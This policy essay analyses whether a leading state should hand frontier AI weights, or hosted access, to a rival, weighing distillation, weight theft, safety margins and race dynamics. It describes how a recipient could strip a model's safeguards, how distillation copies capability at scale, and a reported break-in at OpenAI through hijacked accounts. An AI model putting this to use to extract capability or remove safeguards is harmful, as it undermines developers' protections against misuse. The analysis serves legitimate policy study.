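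Developers may also train models to do well on well-known tests, which makes the models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI guarded against this by including two tests whose questions developers could not see, and its estimate of eight months is only a little above Epoch AI's average. Such training has therefore probably not distorted the overall estimate much.

A larger difficulty is that the measured gap already reflects American help. In their December post *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capability that Chinese models get from China's own chips, researchers and data from the capability they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, and the use of American models in Chinese research. They want to know how the gap would change if American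 companies slowed down. A leader considering a transfer similarly needs to know how long the rival would take to close the gap using only the help it would have without the deal.

The lead could be much longer than seven months. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both the evasion of chip controls and distillation. The company would benefit commercially from those measures, and the estimate describes what might be possible by 2028, so it is best read as an optimistic case. If it is right, stricter controls would lengthen the leader's margin, but transferring the weights would then give away a year or two instead of seven months.

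### Distillation: what a hosted model gives away

With either API access or hosted deployment, a rival can distil the leader's model by sending it many mathematics problems, programming tasks or scientific questions and training its own model on the answers. The rival then avoids the cost of the long trial and error through which the leader's model learned to solve them.

Epoch AI's review of the evidence suggests that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar performance with several times less computing power. The savings vary a lot by subject, as the table shows for DeepSeek-R1 distilled into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

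| Model | School competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the original | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Copy with 32 billion weights | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Copy with 7 billion weights | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Copy with 1.5 billion weights | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest copy kept most of the original's ability in mathematics but less than half of its ability in science. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power by several times but doesn't eliminate it, and that the savings are much larger for a developer that wants only one narrow skill. A state seeking a single dangerous ability would be such a developer.

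Dario Amodei estimated in his July statement for Anthropic that distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. One reason to expect a remaining gap is the time it takes to train a model, which a rival given the weights would not need. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving.

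Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of text, and reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even the larger amount would cost a state only $1.5 million at Kimi K3's launch price. A limit on volume would be a bigger obstacle than the price. At about 26 million tokens a day, Lambda's two-server setup for Kimi K3 would take five months to produce 4 billion tokens and more than ten years to produce 100 billion. A hosting agreement that allowed the recipient only a few servers would therefore prevent distillation at the larger scale. It would also restrict ordinary use, and the recipient could still collect answers through false accounts elsewhere.

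In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation. It accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. They are right that it is common, and American companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing one.

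Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, R without distillation is well above seven months, and a hosting agreement that allowed distillation would use up much of the leader's safety margin.

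Filters on American AI services may limit what a rival can gain through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker than those models at hacking. A plausible reason is that American services block many hacking requests, so a company copying their answers collects few hacking examples. A recipient of the weights could remove the safeguards and generate as many of these examples as it wanted.

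A rival that relies on distillation also depends on the leader's progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse methods to steal. A leader that hosts its model can therefore slow the rival a little by slowing itself. This works less well after the leader hands over the weights, because the recipient can improve the model on its own chips.

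### Using a hosted model for AI research

Without access, the rival has to match the leader's model before AI at that level can help it build the next one. With hosted access, it has that help from the first day. It could ask the leader's model to write training code or design experiments while still building its own equivalent, so some of the work in E would take place during R.

Under a hosting agreement, the model runs on chips that the leader has set aside, so the recipient can keep all of its own chips for experiments. After a transfer, every copy the recipient runs takes up some of those chips. For a rival with few chips, generous hosting could therefore speed up research more than having the weights would, for as long as the hosting lasted.

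The leader's agreement could forbid AI research, but this would be hard to enforce because a request to fix a bug in training software looks much like any other programming task. A limit on the number of chips is easier to enforce.

The table shows how much of the leader's safety margin each form of access might use up. It uses an R of 7 months and an L of 8. The leader is 1.9 times as fast as the rival, which makes E about 15. No one has measured the effect of hosting on R and E, so the figures in the second and third rows are illustrations. An R of 4 matches the smallest gap Epoch AI has recorded.

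| Access | R | E | Margin | What the leader regains by ending access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond today's leaks | 7 | 15 | 14 | – |
| API with tight limits on volume and use | 6 | 15 | 13 | Most of the loss, if it acts early |
| Hosted deployment, AI research allowed | 4 | 13 | 9 | Further help stops, but the recipient keeps the answers and any models trained on them |
| Weight transfer | 0 | 15 | 7 | Nothing, except as newer models make the copy outdated |

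In this illustration, generous hosting uses up 5 months of the leader's margin, not much less than the 7 months used up by a transfer. Hosting is safer because the loss builds up gradually. A leader that stopped after one month would keep most of the 5 months, whereas a leader that transferred the weights would lose all 7 on the first day. This advantage depends on the leader noticing how fast the rival is improving. If the hosting is on the recipient's territory and the hardware protection fails without the leader knowing, R falls to zero while the leader still believes it has a margin of 9 months.

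### If the rival would soon have the weights anyway

A transfer uses up less of the leader's safety margin if the rival is about to get the same capability without it. If China's own developers were two months from matching the leader's model, handing over the weights would use up two months. If Chinese spies already had the weights, R would be zero and the transfer would use up no further time, except through any technical help that came with it.

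Several recent works suggest that theft is a realistic possibility. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal weights or copy methods, and cites a 2024 RAND study for the view that frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also argues that frontier companies could not withstand a state that made them a priority target. It mentions a Chinese engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents related to chip design. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, an essay published by Just Security at the end of November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat these companies' security as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

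*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. It reached the company's internal code and left a harmless proposed change as proof. Hacktron did this without the resources of an intelligence service, although reaching the code is not the same as taking the weights. Harjas fears that a rival could steal a model able to do AI research by itself, which would leave American companies without a lead that gives them time to work on safety.

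That conclusion follows only if the thief can then keep up, which would be difficult with fewer chips. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2025, China steals the weights of a finished American model and goes from about six months behind to about two, but never fully catches up because it has less computing power. The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it isn't evidence, but it has the same structure as the formula, since theft removes R and what is left depends on chips.

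The risk of theft can be put into the calculation. Suppose that the rival has a probability p of stealing the weights in any given month, and would otherwise match them after R months. The lead that the leader can expect to keep without a transfer is then, on average,

(1 − (1 − p)<sup>R</sup>) / p months.

With R at 7 months, a transfer uses up an expected 6.6 months of the leader's margin if p is 2%, 5.2 months if p is 10%, and 3.1 months if p is 30%. So the leader still loses several months even when the risk of theft is rather high. The loss is close to zero only if theft is nearly certain within a few weeks.

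The leader can also reduce p. Parrack suggests that American companies use a slower pace of development to improve their security. A leader that treats theft as inevitable and gives the weights away loses that opportunity. It also gains no protection for its next model, which the same spies will want just as much. A thief also gets less than an invited recipient. It may have to hide its use of the model and work out how to run it without instructions. The leader also remains free to respond, because the thief has given nothing in return.

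### What the margin depends on

The table below summarizes the cases, in months. Most rows use the forum example's L of 8, which is an assumption, not a forecast.

| Scenario | R | E | L | Margin without transfer | Margin after transfer | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum example, cautious figures | 12 | 5 | 8 | 9 | −3 | A lucky rival faces a leader with average luck |
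| Forum example, speed proportional to chips | 18 | 40 | 8 | 50 | 32 | A fifth of the chips means a fifth of the speed |
| Forum example, square-root rule | 18 | 18 | 8 | 28 | 10 | Extra chips add less and less speed |
| Current gap between leading companies | 7 | 15 | 8 | 14 | 7 | The leader is 1.9 times as fast |
| China pools its chips | 7 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 4 | The leader is only 1.5 times as fast |
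| Leader stops chip smuggling and distillation | 18 | 15 | 8 | 25 | 7 | There is more to give away |
| Theft has a 30% chance each month | 3 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 7 | The leader would probably lose the weights anyway |
| Dangerous model is only two months away | 7 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 | Chips have little time to make a difference |
| Present model is already dangerous | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | R is the whole margin |

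In the row where the leader stops the leaks, R is 18 months, the midpoint of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. Fewer smuggled chips would probably also lengthen E, leaving the leader with more than 7 months after a transfer.

The last two rows matter most if AI research is speeding up. An advantage in chips speeds up the leader's remaining work, so it provides a margin of many months when the dangerous model is far off and very few when it is close. If the leader is 1.9 times as fast, the margin after a transfer is 0.9 × L, which is about 7 months if the leader is 8 months from the dangerous model and less than 2 months if it is 2 months away. A leader that doesn't know how close it is can't tell how much margin it would have left.

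## Why might a leader hand over the weights anyway?

A leading state might give up several months of its safety margin if it thought that keeping its lead would provoke a war, or that the rival would hold back only in return for something nobody could take away. Both reasons are serious, but most published arguments for sharing support something other than a single gift of weights, such as sharing every new model, opening laboratories to inspection, or making a hosted service harder to cut off.

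### Could sharing prevent a war?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the AI race to a ten-mile run in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should race an opponent who starts at the beginning, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel. If losing is ten times as bad as winning is good, racing beats cancelling only when the chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

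This reasoning applies better to two equal rivals than to a leader with something to give away. Goldstein and Salib themselves accept that if a lead compounds, as it would if AI speeds up AI research, the leader has more reason to race the further ahead it gets.

Even a leader that is likely to win might share its weights to avoid being attacked before it does. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein and Salib argue that a state falling behind has a strong incentive to attack, because this may be its last chance to avoid permanent military inferiority. They don't expect disarmament to work, because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses its benefits for medicine and the economy, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools. Sharing avoids that loss, since copying a model costs almost nothing and one country's use of it doesn't limit another's.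 If the leader shared each new model, the other side would catch up at once, and neither would gain a decisive military advantage by being first.

Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that experts' estimates of how likely such an attack is vary dramatically. They add that a government might act on its fear of a decisive advantage even if that advantage turned out to be technically impossible. The leader also faces dangers short of war. Belfield thinks a rival unable to win the race could accept the leader's dominance, seek an agreement, or turn to coercion, possibly through sanctions, cyberattacks or a blockade.

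Giving the rival one model would calm its fear only for a while, because the leader could still build the next one faster. Parrack roughly estimates that American research is 1.9 times as fast as the rival's. If so, a seven-month gap would reopen about eight months after the transfer. The leader would then have to share again or face the same risk of attack, from a rival that had meanwhile used the first model to improve its weapons and hacking.

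### A laboratory that both states own

Goldstein and Salib point out that if the two states promised to share every model, either could build a better one in secret and share an inferior one. They therefore propose that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world, perhaps by combining the staff and knowledge of OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to this "OpenSeek", which could quickly build up the world's largest stock of chips. It would train one base model and fine-tune two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, each government would know that it had the best model available.

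A country gains little from a model that it can't run, so the two states would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally. This is a much bigger concession than handing over the weights. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If the same ratio applies to the chips that run models, the United States has 9 units for every 1 that China has. To give each country 5, the United States would have to let China use 4 of its units, which is four times as much as China has now.

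In the joint laboratory, the leader would share its methods too, because Goldstein and Salib want engineers from both countries to exchange ideas freely. A leader that transfers only weights can keep its training code and know-how. In return for sharing them, the leader would no longer need a safety margin against the recipient, as it would in an ordinary transfer, because the two would be building the same model and could slow down together.

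The partnership works only if nobody has a better model elsewhere. Goldstein and Salib expect the most powerful systems to need industrial sites too large to hide, so each side would need transparency only about the other's very best models. They cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear forces and checked each other's, though they acknowledge that these checks later broke down. But a state with a better training method could do more with a smaller, less visible site. Washington would also have to stop its own companies from overtaking the laboratory. If the partnership collapsed, China would keep its copies of the models and everything its engineers had learned.

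### Do states race less when no lead can last?

Uncertainty can drive a race even between states with equally good models. In the online discussion that includes the example of countries X and Y, one participant imagines two such states, each of which sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Each invests more to be safe, notices the other doing the same, and invests more again. API access wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because neither state could tell whether the other was offering its best model or a deliberately weakened one. The participant tentatively concludes that the world would be safer if the major powers had access to each other's models.

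This is a better argument for weak security than for gifts. A spy who can copy anything in a laboratory learns what is there, but the recipient of a gift learns only about the model the leader chose to send. With the weights, the recipient can rule out hidden filters around that model, but not a better model that the leader kept back. A reliable way to prove which model is behind an API would give much of the same reassurance, as the participant accepts.

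Others in the discussion object to the comparison with nuclear arms control, in which each side relaxes once it can count the other's warheads. Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a state more warheads, but access to a rival's model gives it the model's capability. A country with several thousand warheads also gains almost nothing from extra ones, whereas each advance in AI may speed up the next. The recipient would therefore learn more about the leader's position and get a better tool for racing. The participant who favours access concedes this is an important argument against spreading models.

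That participant also thinks a state has less reason to race for a lead that its rival can erase almost at once. One reply is that a company will probably build the crucial model for commercial reasons, whatever the risk of theft. If a rival then stole it, the government would lock down the laboratory and race harder to get ahead again. A secure lead would leave more time to negotiate, which in the example of X and Y means 17 months instead of 5.

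An economic model helps to separate these claims. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms developing a dangerous technology and suggest that the model may also apply to countries. Each firm advances until it stops for good. It earns more if its own technology is better and less if its rival's is. Each advance by the firm in front also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the first point at which

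proportional gain from advancing while the rival stands still ≤ risk of disaster.

A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh don't model sharing, but their condition suggests that sharing could lead a state to stop advancing. Suppose that a month of progress raises a state's future gains by 3%, that equal progress by the rival lowers them by 2%, and that each month of progress at the frontier carries a 1.5% risk of disaster. A state that keeps its progress to itself gains 3%, which is more than the risk, so it continues. If the rival automatically receives every advance, the state gains only 3 − 2 = 1%, which is less than the risk, so it stops.

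A single transfer brings the rival closer to the leader. Fudenberg and Koh assume that when a rival is more advanced, a firm's own next step is proportionally at least as valuable, so the leader would have at least as much reason to continue as before. A single transfer might therefore speed up a race, even though permanent, automatic sharing could slow it.

Restraint also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh find that when each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both race until disaster is certain. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop first. A leader that gives weights to a deeply distrustful rival may therefore get little restraint in return, even if the rival learns a good deal from them about the leader's progress.

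There is some evidence that closing the gap between rivals, even once, could make development safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a race game led to less safe development. In that game, two players who always develop safely earn 59 each, while a player who always develops unsafely against a safe opponent earns 121.6 if no disaster follows. Against a safe opponent, unsafe development therefore has the higher expected payoff unless the risk of disaster is above about 51%. A transfer might make a trailing state more careful, but it might also make the leader less careful, because the leader could then fall behind.

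### Is a gift that nobody can take back a better promise?

A promise of continued access is only as reliable as the government that makes it. Patell and Guest argue that promises about powerful AI are hard to believe because a state that becomes far stronger than its rivals can break its word with few consequences, and because a state's aims can change when its leaders do. They are writing about a promise not to use AI to threaten a rival's survival, but the June 2026 shutdown showed governments that a promise to keep a hosted model running has the same weaknesses.

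Handing over the weights avoids both problems, because once the recipient has the file, it doesn't have to trust the leader's future conduct. The recipient may therefore most value the permanence of the transfer, which is also its biggest drawback for the leader.

However, the gift guarantees the trailing state only the current model. That state mainly fears the leader's next model, or the one after that, and handing over today's weights doesn't oblige the leader to share later models or use them peacefully. Nor does a large sacrifice prove good intentions. Patell and Guest point out that a state planning to dominate its rivals has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a war before it is ready. Such a state would make the same sacrifice to look harmless.

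The leader has its own reason to worry about promises, because it hands over everything on the first day, while the recipient has to keep restraining itself for months afterwards and can stop at any time. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, predicts that Chinese officials would ensure that nobody in China obeyed an agreement to restrain AI. It compares this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under Cold War arms control. It also argues that China, because it is behind, gains most by slowing everyone else down while speeding up its own development.

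The leader can work out how much trust a deal would need. Suppose the rival promises to halt frontier development for 12 months and keeps its promise with probability h. If it breaks the promise, the leader gains nothing. A transfer that uses up 7 months of the safety margin gains time on average only if 12h > 7, so h must be above 58%. For generous hosting that uses up 5 months, h must be above 42%. In practice hosting needs even less trust, because the leader can end the service if it catches the rival cheating.

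### What would a rival pay for access that can end?

A hosted model has one advantage for the recipient over a copy of the weights, which is that the leader can keep replacing it with its newest model. Suppose a month with the newest model is worth 1 unit to the recipient, and the monthly value of a fixed copy halves every six months as better models appear. The weights are then worth about 9.2 units in total. If the leader always hosts its newest model but ends the service with probability c each month, the service is worth 1/c units on average.

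| Chance each month that the leader ends the service | Value of the service | Value of the weights | Value of the weights if secret uses double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 20% | 5 | 9.2 | 18.3 |

A recipient that thinks the service is fairly secure should prefer it for ordinary work, but one that mainly wants the model for secret work should prefer the weights unless it is almost sure that the service will last. The averages leave out the recipient's worst fear, that the leader would end the service in a crisis, when the recipient needed the model most.

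No leader has yet offered a rival this choice, so we can only guess how much restraint the rival would agree to in return. It may not be much. Chinese companies already get some access to American models through false accounts, and a formal service would replace part of what they have for free. Beijing has also refused American technology that it could have bought, including Nvidia's H20 chips. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* discusses whether that decision had any rational basis. Fear of depending on a foreign supplier would be one. But Nvidia had weakened the H20 to satisfy export rules, so we can infer little from the refusal about how China would respond to the offer of a frontier model.

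The leader could give itself more to lose by cutting off service. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its word. They propose this as a guarantee against aggression, but it could also back a hosting agreement, under which the leader would lose the chips if it cut off the recipient without good cause. Deciding how many chips to put at risk would be difficult, because a stock that seems valuable today might be trivial to a state with much better AI. Such a state might also be able to take the chips back by force.

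Sealed hardware is another way to make access permanent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes giving another state "irrevocable private black box access" to a model. The leader would load the model onto sealed chips under the recipient's control and give up the power to switch it off. The recipient could use it in private but couldn't copy the weights, retrain the model or remove its safeguards. The recipient would get a lasting benefit, and the leader would keep most of what it would lose by transferring the weights, though it still couldn't see or stop harmful use.

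The obstacle is the hardware, because an attacker might need to break only one device to extract the model, according to Aarne and Petrie (2025) in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, and a rival afraid of being overtaken may not wait. Aarne and Petrie expect a trailing state to press for shared capability early, while it still has military and economic strength to bargain with. They think a leading state would much prefer to keep its technological advantage and promise that its AI won't threaten the other's security. The two sides might therefore disagree about what kind of deal to make before they discuss its terms.

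### Is one state's lead itself the danger?

Some people would want a leader to share its best models even if the rival posed no threat. Belfield warns that a national AI project would concentrate a great deal of power, which someone could misuse to undermine democracy at home. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state that won a race to superintelligence would put its own survival and system of government at substantial risk. On this view, a second state with an equal model protects the world from whoever controls the first.

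Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because AI could soon allow repression on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between countries. The concern about repression doesn't depend on Anthropic's commercial interests. A balance between two states restrains what each can do to the other, but not what either can do to its own citizens. A transfer could strengthen a government that faces no free elections or independent courts.

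A second holder also adds a second chance of disaster. If each state independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with the model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75%. Sharing would then have to reduce the danger from concentrated power by almost 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. This calculation fits misuse, such as making a biological weapon, better than accidents in frontier development. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced developer creates new risk. If they are right about accidents, a second copy of an existing model adds no accident risk until the recipient builds a more advanced one.

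The rival would probably build an equal model anyway, perhaps seven months later, so the dispute is largely about what could happen in those months. If one government could use that time to seize control that nobody could later undo, sharing the weights might prevent it. If not, the balance of power would return without a transfer, and sharing would give the rival seven more months to misuse the model and leave less time to prepare defences.

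### Sharing something less than the best weights

A leader could share narrow models built for defence, such as one that designs vaccines or finds flaws in the recipient's own software. In return, the rival could promise to stop its riskiest AI development and not to steal the leader's weights. The leader would lose little if the models really were narrow. But defensive and offensive hacking skills are hard to separate, and a model that knows enough biology to design vaccines may help with weapons. A rival might also think a few specialised models too little in return for halting its own frontier programme.

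A leader can limit a gift of weights more easily by choosing an older model than by restricting how the rival uses it. If the rival is seven months behind and both sides are improving at the same pace, giving it a five-month-old model shortens the lead by only about two months. The rival would also offer less in return, because it gains less. An older model might still suit a first exchange, in which each side makes a small concession and watches how the other responds before making a larger one.

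Belfield also suggests using licensed operators. An American-led project would train the model and pass the weights to approved companies or public agencies in the participating countries. These operators could fine-tune the model for local uses but would give everyone else only API access. An international agency would watch for copying and dangerous fine-tuning, much as inspectors check nuclear power stations for missing fuel.

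Belfield designed this arrangement for American allies and thinks including an adversary would create an unacceptably high risk of theft. A rival government could order an operator on its own territory to hand over the weights. An operator in a neutral country would be safer for the leader. It might also be more acceptable to the rival than a service on the leader's servers, because the leader could not cut off access on its own. Both states would have to trust the neutral country's government and its security.

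In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest an international partnership that would develop or acquire advanced AI and give its members access. Countries could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral group with strong models might also make it less dangerous for any one country to fall behind. Ho and colleagues doubt that such a partnership could share powerful general models without spreading dangerous abilities, and say it might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. Those states could include the rival whose restraint the leader most wants.

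### When would a transfer be the right choice?

The leader should compare a transfer with the best offer of hosted access the rival would accept, not with a flat refusal. Suppose hosting would leave a 7% chance of war and a transfer would lower it to 4%, but the lost months would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point. The transfer is then better only if the catastrophe would be less than three times as bad as the war.

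The case for a transfer is strongest when the rival is close to attacking, refuses any service that the leader could end, and offers restraint that inspectors can check. It is also fairly strong when the rival is about to build or steal an equal model, though the leader then has little left to bargain with. If the rival would accept a hosted model backed by collateral, the leader can get much of the same restraint without taking an irreversible step. If a far more dangerous model is only a few months away, a transfer could use up the time the leader needs to make that model safe, even if both governments sincerely meant to keep the agreement.
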